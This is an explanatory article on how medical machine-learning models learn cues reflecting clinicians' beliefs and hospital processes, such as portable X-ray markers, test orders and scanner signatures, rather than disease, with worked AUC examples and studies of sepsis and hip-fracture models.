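# Models that learn the data collector's beliefs instead of facts about the world

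## What does it mean for a model to learn the collector's beliefs?

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples. Its developers supply many records, each with a label (such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia"), and a training algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as they can. The model can use anything in a record that correlates with the label, not only the evidence its developers had in mind. This often includes the opinion of whoever made the record.

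Chest X-rays are one example. Most patients go to the radiology department to be X-rayed on a fixed machine, but a technician brings a portable machine to those who are too ill to move. The American College of Radiology's *ACR–SPR–STR Practice Parameter for the Performance of Portable (Mobile Unit) Chest Radiography* lists the patients who qualify, including those who are critically ill or medically unstable, are on life support, or have a condition that rules out transport. Somebody has therefore judged how sick the patient is before the X-ray is taken, and the image carries a trace of that judgement, often as the word PORTABLE printed near the edge. The blog post *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* examines a neural network that looks for enlarged hearts, and heatmaps show that the network gives weight to the printed word as well as to the heart. The word is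 useful evidence because many patients who need the portable machine have advanced heart disease, but it only reflects what the staff who sent the machine already knew.

### From the fact to the label

A patient's condition reaches the training data through a chain of events. The patient either has pneumonia or does not. The collector, meaning whoever decides what to record, how and when, forms a belief about which is true. Based on that belief, the collector chooses, for example, which machine to use or which test to order. That choice produces a record, which a person or software then labels. The acquisition process is all the choices and instruments that turn a piece of the world into a labelled record.

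*The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same chain for laboratory tests. The patient's physiology and the hospital's habits shape whether a clinician intends to order a test. An intended test happens unless the patient dies or leaves first, and only a test produces a value. The paper gives the example of four patients and a blood lactate test. Two had the test, with results of 4.2 and 1.1. The other two did not, but a data table needs something in every cell, so analysts commonly fill the gap with a code such as −1. A model that takes the lactate column as input therefore receives a blood measurement for two patients and a doctor's decision for the other two.

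The links between illness, belief and choice are imperfect. Beliefs can be wrong, and choices can have other reasons. For example, the radiologists' guidance also recommends portable films for checking the position of tubes. Illness can also force the choice with hardly any belief about the diagnosis involved, because a patient on life support has to be X-rayed in bed whatever anyone thinks about pneumonia. Whatever the reason for the choice, a model can learn to predict the label from it as long as the two are correlated.

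### Belief cues, batch cues and judged labels

A belief cue is a trace in the data of a choice the collector made because of what they thought the answer was. The portable machine is one, at least to the extent that the staff's view of how ill a patient is correlates with their view of what the patient has. The patient's posture may be another. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, a study of networks that separate COVID-19 from other pneumonias on X-rays, suggests that severity affects whether patients stand or lie down for the picture. The study offers this as a possible explanation for what its networks had detected, but does not test it.

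A batch cue correlates with the label only because differently labelled data came from different sources, which can happen without anyone having believed anything about a particular patient. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) describes a public collection of brain scans in which almost all the images without a tumour come from one source. A network that recognises the look of that source's images can predict "no tumour" without using any information about the brain. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) similarly distinguishes signs of treatment and diagnosis notes from the "style" that a hospital's scanners and protocols give its images.

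Some cues are both batch cues and signs of what someone believed. The COVID-19 study also raises the possibility that a hospital keeps one X-ray machine for its COVID ward. That machine's signature would look like a batch cue, but patients would be on the ward because someone thought they had COVID.

The distinction between batch cues and belief cues still matters when a model is used at a new hospital. A batch cue usually stops working there, so a test at the new hospital exposes it, but a belief cue may keep working. Clinicians everywhere send the portable machine to the sickest patients. *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* points out that a model relying on this cue would probably do well at other hospitals too, yet be of little use to clinicians, who order the film to find out what is in the lungs.

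The collector's beliefs can also reach the model through the label itself, when the label is a judgement. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) gives a simple test, which is whether the label would have been different if someone had edited the image before it was labelled. Editing the image would not change a biopsy result, but it would change a radiologist's hand-drawn outline of a tumour. A model trained on such outlines learns to "replicate this particular manual annotation process" instead of predicting the true anatomy. The collector's belief is itself the training target, so the model can learn it without any other cue, and a model that fits the labels perfectly also reproduces the collector's mistakes.

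Even biopsy labels depend partly on belief. Castro and colleagues note that doctors biopsy a mole only when it looks suspicious, so doctors' beliefs determine which moles have a biopsy label. Labels drawn from radiologists' written reports are even harder to interpret, because the radiologist may have seen the blood tests as well as the image, and radiologists differ in how readily they mention a possible diagnosis.

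Judged labels also matter outside medicine. A rater is a person, or a model standing in for one, who judges an AI system's outputs. Developers train a reward model to score outputs using raters' judgements, so all of its training labels are judged labels. They then use the reward model to train another model.

### Shortcut, confounder, leakage

Several research fields have encountered this problem separately and given it different names. The most common is "shortcut", which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. In the paper's toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons using training pictures in which the stars are always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons are always in the other two. The network does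 well on new pictures with the same layout but does no better than guessing once the shapes move, because it learned to use position instead of shape. Testing it on pictures with the old layout could not reveal this, since rules based on shape and position give the same answers there.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) makes the idea exact. Split the input into a core part and a spurious part, the cue. The cue then satisfies two conditions:

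- in training, P(label | core, cue) ≠ P(label | core), so the cue adds information about the label;
- in deployment, P(label | core, cue) = P(label | core), so it adds none.

Shortcut learning is reliance on the cue. Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on where the model will be used. The portable machine is a shortcut in a hospital that images everybody in bed. It doesn't meet the definition in a hospital with the same habits as the first, even though the model still relies on the staff's opinion.

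A confounder is a common cause of two things, which makes them correlate even though neither causes the other. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) rightly criticizes much machine-learning work for using the word to mean the shortcut feature itself. In the X-ray case, the portable machine is the shortcut feature and the illness is the confounder, because the illness leads to both the use of that machine and the diagnosis.

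Leakage has a narrow and a broad sense. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) defines it as the introduction of information about the target that should not legitimately be available. An antibiotic order that a doctor wrote after diagnosing pneumonia is a clear case, because it would not exist yet when the prediction was useful. The portable machine is less clear, because anyone who has the image may also know which machine took it. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) counts any spurious relationship that arises from how people collected, sampled or processed the data, so the machine counts as leakage whenever the scientific claim is about lungs. Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026) write in *Label leakage through file headers* that a result on medical images is about anatomy only if there is no other way to obtain the label.

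Researchers also use the term "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to small involuntary movements by the person in front of it. The term now covers all kinds of shortcuts, but it fits belief cues best because the horse was picking up a human's expectation of the answer.

### A worked example

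Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are sick and 800 are well. The staff, who are good at their jobs but not perfect, send 160 of the sick patients and 80 of the well ones to the portable machine, and everyone else to the fixed one.

The usual score for a model on such a task is the AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Suppose a model ignores the lungs entirely and gives every portable image a high score and every fixed image a low one. Draw one sick and one well patient at random:

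- The sick patient was on the portable machine and the well one on the fixed machine with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The model ranks this pair correctly.
- Both were on the same kind of machine with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. The pair ties, which adds 0.13.
- In the remaining 2% of pairs the model has the order backwards.

The AUC is 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85. A developer who saw only that number might conclude that the model could recognise the disease. (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, got a similar AUC of 0.861 on real X-rays from two hospital systems by sorting on the hospital alone, which is a batch cue.) At a hospital that images everyone on portable machines, the model gives all patients the same score, so every pair ties and the AUC is 0.5.

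### Why training favours the cue

Most models would make some use of the lungs. Suppose the image can also show a pale patch in the lung, which appears in 60% of the sick and 20% of the well. Suppose too that the patch and the machine are independent given the disease, meaning that among the sick the patch is equally common on both machines, and likewise among the well. The 1,000 patients then fall into four groups.

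| Machine | Patch in the lung | Sick | Well | Share who are sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable | Yes | 96 | 16 | 86% |
| Portable | No | 64 | 64 | 50% |
| Fixed | Yes | 24 | 144 | 14% |
| Fixed | No | 16 | 576 | 3% |

A patient with a patch has a 14% risk of being sick on the fixed machine and an 86% risk on the portable one. The patch triples the odds on both machines, but the starting odds differ. The fixed machine has 40 sick patients and 720 well ones, so the patch raises the odds from 1 to 18 to 3 to 18, a risk of one in seven. On the portable machine, it raises them from 2 to 1 to 6 to 1. The machine affects the risk more than the patch does, so a patient with clear lungs on the portable machine is more likely to be sick than a patient with a patch on the fixed one.

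Training pushes a model towards exactly these percentages, because the usual penalty is smallest, on average, when the model's probability for each group equals the share of that group who are sick. A model that used only the patch would give 43% to everyone who had one. That is too high for the fixed machine and too low for the portable one, so its average penalty would be larger. Its AUC would be 0.70, against 0.90 for the model that also uses the machine. The second model is better by every measure available inside the hospital, and no model could predict better from these two pieces of information.

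At the hospital where everyone has a portable image, and where disease and patches are as common as before, the second model still predicts an 86% chance of disease for patients with a patch, though only 43% of them are sick. It predicts 50% for patients without a patch, of whom 11% are sick. Its AUC falls to 0.70, so it ranks patients no better than the patch alone would. At a hospital that assigns machines by coin toss, its AUC is even lower, at 0.60, because the choice of machine is now unrelated to disease and the model still gives it more weight than the patch.

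More data from the first hospital would not help, because a million patients would give the same four percentages, only more precisely. Geirhos and colleagues point out more generally that growing a dataset does not remove opportunities for shortcuts, because even very large datasets contain systematic biases. Staff with more accurate judgement would, in a sense, make the problem worse, because the choice of machine would predict the label better and a model would gain more by using it.

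So far the model has used the cue only as much as the statistics justify, but real networks can rely on it more than that. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it from the input. The experiments used artificial data with two features. One matched the label 90% of the time, and the other was less reliable but had a much stronger signal. Each trained network was compared with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data, which also uses both features to some degree. Linear models stayed close to the optimum. Networks with a single hidden layer of nonlinear units relied more on the more available feature than the optimal classifier did, and deeper networks relied on it more still. When the signal was strong enough,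 the networks preferred that feature even though it was less reliable.

The two properties also interact. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut became more available to the network as its correlation with the true label rose. The strength of the preference seems to depend on the architecture. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained small transformers (the design behind current language models) and plain multilayer networks on artificial puzzles of adjustable difficulty. The transformers handled noise better but had more trouble learning features that were complex and highly predictive, even with a lot of data. The comparison is loose because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings.

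None of these experiments used hospital data, but the X-ray case is similar because a printed word near the edge of the frame is easier to extract than a faint patch in the lung. *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* reports, from a first look at heatmaps, that networks seemed to rely more on the surroundings of the image for pneumonia than for enlarged hearts, and suggests this is because the signs of pneumonia are harder to find.

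## Do models trained on hospital records predict illness or doctors' suspicion?

A hospital's electronic records store the staff's opinions directly, whereas an X-ray shows them only through a printed word or the patient's posture. When a doctor orders a blood culture, the record includes the order and its time. Outside routine screening, doctors usually order one because somebody suspects an infection. Medical records are therefore the easiest place to see how much of a model's accuracy comes from the illness and how much from the staff's beliefs about it.

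### The order and the result

*Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) compared illness and doctors' suspicion as predictors of whether a patient would be alive three years later. It covered 272 kinds of laboratory test and 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals in one year. The first analysis ignored the test results and considered only whether a patient had had each test. After adjustment for age, sex and race, having had the test was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests. Patients who had the test were more likely to die for 211 of these tests and less likely to die for the other 22, which included tests that doctors typically order at routine check-ups, such as cholesterol.

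Agniel and colleagues then compared each test's result with its timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient last had the same test. The result or the timing improved the prediction for 174 tests, and the timing improved it more for 118 of those.

The main example is the white blood cell count, which rises in many infections. Of the patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% were alive three years later, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with a high one. Patients with normal results at night fared worse than patients with abnormal results in the afternoon because the patients whom doctors see at 4 am are generally sick. Repeat tests show the same pattern. Only 78.9% of patients survived when a normal count came less than a day after the previous test, compared with more than 95% when an abnormal count came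 after a gap of at least a year.

The time between tests seems to account for much of timing's advantage. In models of a single test, where there is no such interval, the best single predictor was the result (or its "high" or "low" flag) for 126 of 248 tests and the hour or day for 118.

The timing of a test also reflects things other than doctors' beliefs. Early-morning tests are much more likely than afternoon ones to be for patients already in hospital, and Agniel and colleagues found that this explained some, but not all, of the link between the hour of a test and survival. Some blood values also vary naturally over the day. Because the models were deliberately simple, the study measures how much information test orders contain, not whether any model in use relies on it.

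### Predictions from the bill

If orders carry this much information, a model might do well without any test results. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) tested this using administrative data from 42.9 million US hospital admissions. A hospital's list of charges might show that a patient had two troponin tests (which doctors order when they suspect a heart attack), a chest X-ray and an aspirin, but it contains no test results, blood pressure readings or doctor's notes. A neural network predicted three outcomes from the first calendar day's charges, plus demographic and admission details. Its performance is compared with that of published models that had the full record.

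| Outcome | AUC from charges | AUC from the full record |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe the gap as modest, which slightly understates it for deaths. The charges model puts 11% of pairs in the wrong order and the full-record model 5%, so the rest of the record removes more than half of the errors. However, the comparison favored the full-record model, which had a full 24 hours of data and was tuned separately for each of its two hospitals. The charges model had only half an hour of data for a patient who arrived at 11:30 pm.

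Similar scores mean that a model could achieve most of the full-record models' accuracy from clinicians' actions alone, so a high AUC by itself is poor evidence that a model has learned anything about physiology. They don't prove that the full-record models rely on orders, since two models can reach the same accuracy using different information. Many charges are also routine and don't reflect a clinician's belief, and the data don't identify which ones.

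Another experiment does suggest that the models learn doctors' beliefs. A network trained only on heart-attack patients predicted their outcomes better than the network trained on all patients, despite having far fewer examples. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest that the same doctor's order means different things in different contexts. Once a doctor has diagnosed a heart attack, there is a standard course of care, and departures from it are informative.

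### The Epic sepsis model

Testing whether a model in use depends on clinicians' actions requires looking at the predictions it made before they acted. Researchers at the University of Michigan did this for the Epic Sepsis Model, which was among the most widely used prediction models in US hospitals and is made by Epic Systems, a hospital record software company. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. The model computes a risk score between 0 and 100 every 20 minutes, and its inputs include whether the patient is on antibiotics.

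*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined 77,582 hospitalizations, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. Hospital records don't directly show when staff first suspect sepsis, so the study used a recognition proxy for that moment: the earliest order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate measurement. In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

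The hospital's system raised an alert when the score reached 6, so Kamran and colleagues represented each hospitalization by its highest score up to a cut-off time. They then moved the cut-off earlier.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

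The 0.87 includes scores from after the patient already had sepsis, so it does not measure early warning. Researchers usually report the 0.62, and similar results are not unique to Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a pooled AUC of 0.65, while Epic's own range was 0.76 to 0.83. In the bottom row, about 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, roughly the same as among all patients, so an alert at that stage was no more informative than picking a patient at random.

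Counting only scores from before the blood culture order lowered the AUC to 0.53, while counting only those from before the order for fluids left it at 0.61. Kamran and colleagues note that clinicians may order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis, so the difference fits the idea that the model was benefiting from their suspicion.

### Suspicion, or just less data?

One objection is that any model would do worse with an earlier cut-off, because the cut-off removes everything else recorded in the meantime along with the traces of suspicion. The typical sepsis patient had 22 orders on record at the first sign of treatment, against 79 when the criteria were met.

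In reply, Kamran and colleagues divided the sepsis patients into five groups by the number of orders available when treatment began. In every group, the model's predictions were worse before treatment than before patients met the sepsis criteria. But the gap shrank as the number of orders rose, so the amount of data does matter.

They also built a simple comparison model that used no orders, only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. With the earlier cut-off, its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Taken at face value, the earlier cut-off explains about 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop, and the model's use of orders might explain the remaining 0.06. This subtraction is rough because the two models differ in other ways, and because the comparison model also reflects staff beliefs, since worried staff measure vital signs more often.

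The scoring rule may also have contributed, because the highest of many scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few. Half of the Michigan sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, while patients without sepsis typically stayed for 86 hours. If their whole stays counted, patients without sepsis had far more chances to produce one high score, and an earlier cut-off for the sepsis patients widened that difference. That would help explain why the AUC ended up below 0.5 and why the comparison model's AUC fell too. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the scoring rule can matter. A later version of the Epic model got an AUC of 0.86 from each patient's highest score but 0.62 when every prediction counted separately. In that study, using the highest score probably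 made the model look better, because most patients without sepsis went home within hours.

The Michigan study gives good evidence that, at that hospital, the model did not pick out sepsis patients before the staff had begun to act. It is less certain how much of the model's later accuracy came from the staff's suspicion. In Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, describes that influence as something the team suspects.

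### The updated model

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system can tune on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, including Michigan. The AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 using only predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria, and 0.80 to 0.90 using only those made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. In the cases the model caught, the alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that first order, depending on the site.

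This result is very different from 0.47, and it shows that dependence on clinicians' actions is a property of the particular model, not of hospital records as such. Caution is still needed because clinicians could see the new model's alerts during the study, so the alerts may have prompted some of the orders they seemed to predict. Wong and colleagues consider this a limited problem because the hospitals had already used alerts from the old version and the rate of sepsis did not change.

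The definition of sepsis is a bigger difficulty. The study used Sepsis-3, a set of criteria that requires both failing organs and a suspected infection, and it counted an infection as suspected only if clinicians ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis everybody missed therefore counts as not having had it. The label depends partly on clinicians' judgment, like the radiologists' outlines of tumours, so a model that predicts it hours ahead is partly predicting whom clinicians will suspect. Moving the cut-off cannot fix this, because it doesn't change the label.

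In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) removed the problem of visible alerts by running the updated model silently on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham hospitals. For Sepsis-3, the AUC was 0.89, and it did not fall when they kept only predictions made before the blood culture or antibiotic orders. This result is only weakly reassuring, because the study already timed the onset of Sepsis-3 from the culture or antibiotics, so excluding later predictions could hardly have removed much.

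The lactate order was a more independent cut-off, and there the AUC fell to 0.75, still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. But the precision of the alerts, averaged over possible thresholds, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. This probably means that the cut-off changed the mix of patients as well as the information available, so the two AUCs are hard to compare.

Easy cases also raised the overall AUC. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home. Among patients whom doctors admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was only 0.75 without a cut-off for treatment.

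### Why this is not ordinary leakage

The usual safeguard against leakage is to check timestamps, so that a prediction for this afternoon doesn't use a discharge code or a note from the next day. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, point out that a doctor's order passes this check. If a doctor orders a culture at 2 pm, the order is legitimately in the record when the model runs at 2:15. But if the hospital wants the model to warn before anyone suspects illness, the order won't be there yet in the cases that matter.

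Suppose doctors suspect sepsis in 100 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of those 100 have it. Of the other 900, 9 have it. The doctors order cultures for 80 of the patients they suspect, 32 of whom have sepsis. Routine screening adds orders for 100 of the other patients, one of whom has sepsis. A model is given only the orders. Of the 180 patients with an order, 33 have sepsis (18%), compared with 16 of the 820 without one (2%). Ranking patients by whether they have an order gives an AUC of 0.76, with every timestamp intact.

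A doctor learns nothing from the model's output, because the doctor already knew that the suspected patients had a 40% risk and the others a 1% risk, and within each group an order makes no difference to the risk. Before anyone places an order, the model gives all 1,000 patients the same score.

Yang and colleagues prove the general case. Let *W* be the illness, *B* the clinician's assessment, *A* the recorded actions, *V* the model's other inputs and *S* its output, which it computes from *V* and *A*. Write I(X; Y | Z) for the amount that Y reveals about X to someone who already knows Z. Assume that the actions reveal nothing about the illness beyond what *V* and *B* already do. Then:

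- I(W; A | V) can be positive, and it equals the improvement that the actions make to the best possible prediction (on the standard logarithmic penalty);
- I(W; S | V, B) = 0, so the output tells the clinician nothing that the other inputs and the clinician's own assessment did not.

Any test that compares the model with and without the orders will therefore show a real improvement. The improvement disappears only when the model is compared with what the clinician already thinks, *B*, which the data don't record.

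For the same reason, an alert can count as early even if clinicians have already started to act. In the Michigan data, clinicians ordered antibiotics a median of 55 minutes before the patient met the sepsis criteria. For a patient with that median gap, an alert 30 minutes before meeting the criteria would count as half an hour of warning, though it came 25 minutes after the antibiotic order.

Yang and colleagues recommend choosing a recognition proxy in advance, testing the model only on predictions made before the proxy occurs, and repeating the test with other plausible proxies, though none of the available ones is very good.

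| Recognition proxy | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Written suspicion | A ward note that mentions a possible infection | Staff write it late or not at all |
| Investigation | Blood culture, lactate, scan, specialist consultation | May be routine screening |
| Treatment | Antibiotics, fluids, transfer to intensive care | Comes after the decision |
| Documentation | Diagnosis codes, complication registries | Can lag by days |

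A doctor may also have been worried for an hour before ordering anything, and that worry can affect the inputs, for example through extra measurements. A good score on data from before the order therefore shows only that the model made its prediction before the order, possibly after the doctor had become worried. If the AUC falls when the test is limited to this earlier data, the fall does not measure how much the model relied on clinicians' judgement, because the limit also changes which patients and hours are tested. Removing the order columns would not settle the question either, because a test result is in the record only if someone ordered the test, and data alone cannot in general separate illness from doctors' suspicion.

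### When suspicion is worth using

Clinicians' concern is evidence about a patient's health, and often very good evidence. Agniel and colleagues argue against treating it as noise, because an order at 4 am "captures the physician's experience, intuition, and assessment" of things the record seldom contains in any other form. They also cite earlier work that found cardiac arrest was more likely in patients whose nurses recorded vital signs more often. Those nurses may have noticed something that the measurements did not yet show.

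CONCERN, an early-warning system for hospitals, deliberately draws on nurses' suspicions by using patterns in their documentation as inputs. The result that Yang and colleagues prove does not count against this design, because it concerns a clinician who already holds the belief. The doctor responsible for a patient may not know that a nurse is worried, and Yang and colleagues accept that passing on existing judgement can be valuable. Showing that the system helps requires comparing patients whose doctors see the warnings with patients whose doctors do not, because a high AUC would not be enough.

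Other uses don't require the model to detect illness before doctors do. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest using such models to plan staffing and beds, because the doctors' collective opinion is a sensible guide to how sick the current patients are. Agniel and colleagues mention research on insurance claims, which lack test results but can show when a test was repeated. For some tests, a quick repeat suggests that the first result was abnormal. A model of clinicians' actions could also help check their judgment. If it predicts a low risk from the doctors' behaviour, but a model trained only on scans predicts a high one, one estimate is probably wrong and a person should review the case.

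The conditions are stricter for decisions about individual patients. The belief must exist by the time the hospital wants the prediction, and the prediction must go to someone who doesn't already hold that belief. The model must also keep up with what the clinicians learn. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who orders a test for a dangerous condition and rules the condition out when the result is normal. The model still reports a high risk because it has learned from the order. If the doctor responds with more tests, the orders no longer mean what they did in the training data.

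Ordering habits also differ between hospitals, so a model that depends on test orders needs to be validated again at each new hospital. Yang and colleagues are most concerned about places that are short of staff or laboratory capacity. Clinicians there order fewer tests, so the model would have the least information about patients nobody has had time to examine.

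## How do scanners and hospitals give away the diagnosis in an image?

The make of the machine, the ward and the patient's condition can all affect how an X-ray looks. Their traces are in the same pixels as the anatomy, so a developer can't remove the evidence of staff decisions by deleting a column, as they might with tabular data.

### How the process gets into the pixels

Some of the traces are specific things in the picture, such as the patient's posture, tubes that doctors have inserted, or marks they have drawn on the skin before surgery. Technicians also place a small metal token at the edge of the picture to mark left or right, and hospitals use different tokens. Other traces affect the whole picture, because detectors differ and so does the software that sets the contrast or compresses the file.

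Zech and colleagues, who got an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia by sorting X-rays by hospital alone, also trained a network to identify the hospital system that a chest X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95% of test images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in the United States, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai in New York and 95.6% of those from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The metal tokens were especially useful for this, but covering them would probably not have hidden the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. The regions are not fully separate, though, because each position in the network's last layer also draws on the surrounding image.

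The same thing happened inside a single hospital. Mount Sinai took portable X-rays on its wards and in its emergency department, and a network identified where each of 6,254 test images came from without error. The researchers found out why only afterwards, by looking through the images. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines, whose images the archive stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was present in 41% of the ward X-rays and 33% of the emergency department ones, so recognising the machine would help a network predict the diagnosis.

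### What a model gains from recognising the hospital

To test whether this affects diagnosis, Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia on X-rays from NIH, from Mount Sinai, and from both. They compared each network's AUC on new images from the hospitals it was trained on with its AUC on images from elsewhere. The study used 158,323 X-rays in all.

| Training data | New images, same source | The other large hospital | Indiana |
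|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

In three of the five comparisons with an outside hospital (0.695, 0.717 and 0.815), the drop was too large to attribute to chance. The other two drops may also be real, because the Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few for precise estimates.

The network trained on both sources had the highest score of the three, but its 0.931 overstates how well it detects pneumonia. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, about the same as the single-source networks. Pooling the data had hardly improved its ability to compare two patients from the same hospital. The higher combined score came from comparing Mount Sinai patients with NIH patients. For that, the network only had to recognise the hospital, because 34% of the Mount Sinai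 images were labelled as pneumonia and only 1% of the NIH images were. Part of that gap came from the software that labelled Mount Sinai's reports, which counted a case as positive whenever the radiologist raised pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sources.

Hospitals differ in many ways, so the researchers also ran an experiment that varied only how common pneumonia was at each one. Every training set had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH, and 5% of all the patients had pneumonia. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai (9.9% of its patients against 0.1% at NIH), the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Putting nearly all the cases at NIH had a similar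 effect. The networks could presumably identify the hospital in every version, but they relied heavily on that information only when the hospital predicted the label.

### Hip fractures

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) examined individual orders rather than whole hospitals. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 Mount Sinai patients, and 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture. Besides the fracture, they tried to predict five facts about the patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 about how the hospital handled the case, such as the scanner, the department, the technician and whether the order was marked as a priority.

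Models using only the image predicted all 20 better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner's model, 0.98 for its manufacturer, 0.79 for order priority and 0.78 for the fracture itself, so the models predicted the urgency of the request about as well as the fracture. A model given data on how the hospital handled the case, but no image, predicted fractures better, with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image made no difference.

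To find out where the image model's 0.78 came from, Badgeley and colleagues built matched test sets, in which the positive and negative cases were gathered in the same way. They paired each X-ray that had a fracture with the most similar X-ray that didn't, based on a list of variables. If the two groups have the same mix of scanners, ages and priorities, recognising those things doesn't help a model, but being able to see fractures helps as much as before.

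| How the non-fracture X-rays were chosen | AUC of the image model |
|---|---|
| All of them, without selection | 0.78 |
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

The last figure is statistically indistinguishable from chance (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). Matching on age and sex alone would not have revealed a problem.

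This evidence is strong, but it comes from a fairly weak model. Badgeley and colleagues took a network that others had trained on everyday photographs, shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, and reduced the network's output to ten numbers that captured as much of the variation between images as possible. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of those numbers. A thin fracture line probably had little effect on them, and the training set had only 572 X-rays with fractures. The study therefore shows that a model can reach 0.78 with no measurable ability to detect a fracture, but not that a network would rely on the scanner if it could detect both equally well.

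Even a mild dependence of this kind is a practical problem for a radiologist who already knows that the patient is 85 and fell this morning. If the model's score reflects those same facts, a radiologist who adds it to what they know counts them twice. In a simulation of this by Badgeley and colleagues, patient data alone gave an AUC of 0.79. Combining the data with the image model's score as if the two were independent gave 0.84, and a model that learned from both together, which could account for the overlap, gave 0.86.

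### Why another hip fracture model held up

Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching on a hip fracture model that William Gale and colleagues had built in Adelaide, Australia. The model scored 0.99 on both a random selection and the matched one.

The two projects differed in many ways. Gale's team in Adelaide had twice as many training images, and 12% of them showed fractures. All their patients came from emergency departments. The New York patients also came from wards and outpatient clinics, which gave the hospital's process more chance to vary with the diagnosis. People had partly checked the Adelaide labels by hand, while the New York labels came entirely from software that read clinical notes. The Adelaide system also used two networks, one to find the hip joint and crop the image to it, and another to examine the crop at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

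Badgeley and colleagues suggest that the crop helped by removing the edges of the image, which contain many cues. That may be part of the explanation, but I would not expect a crop to hide the scanner, because Zech's network could identify the hospital from most regions of a chest X-ray.

​ The higher resolution seems at least as important, because it kept the fracture visible.

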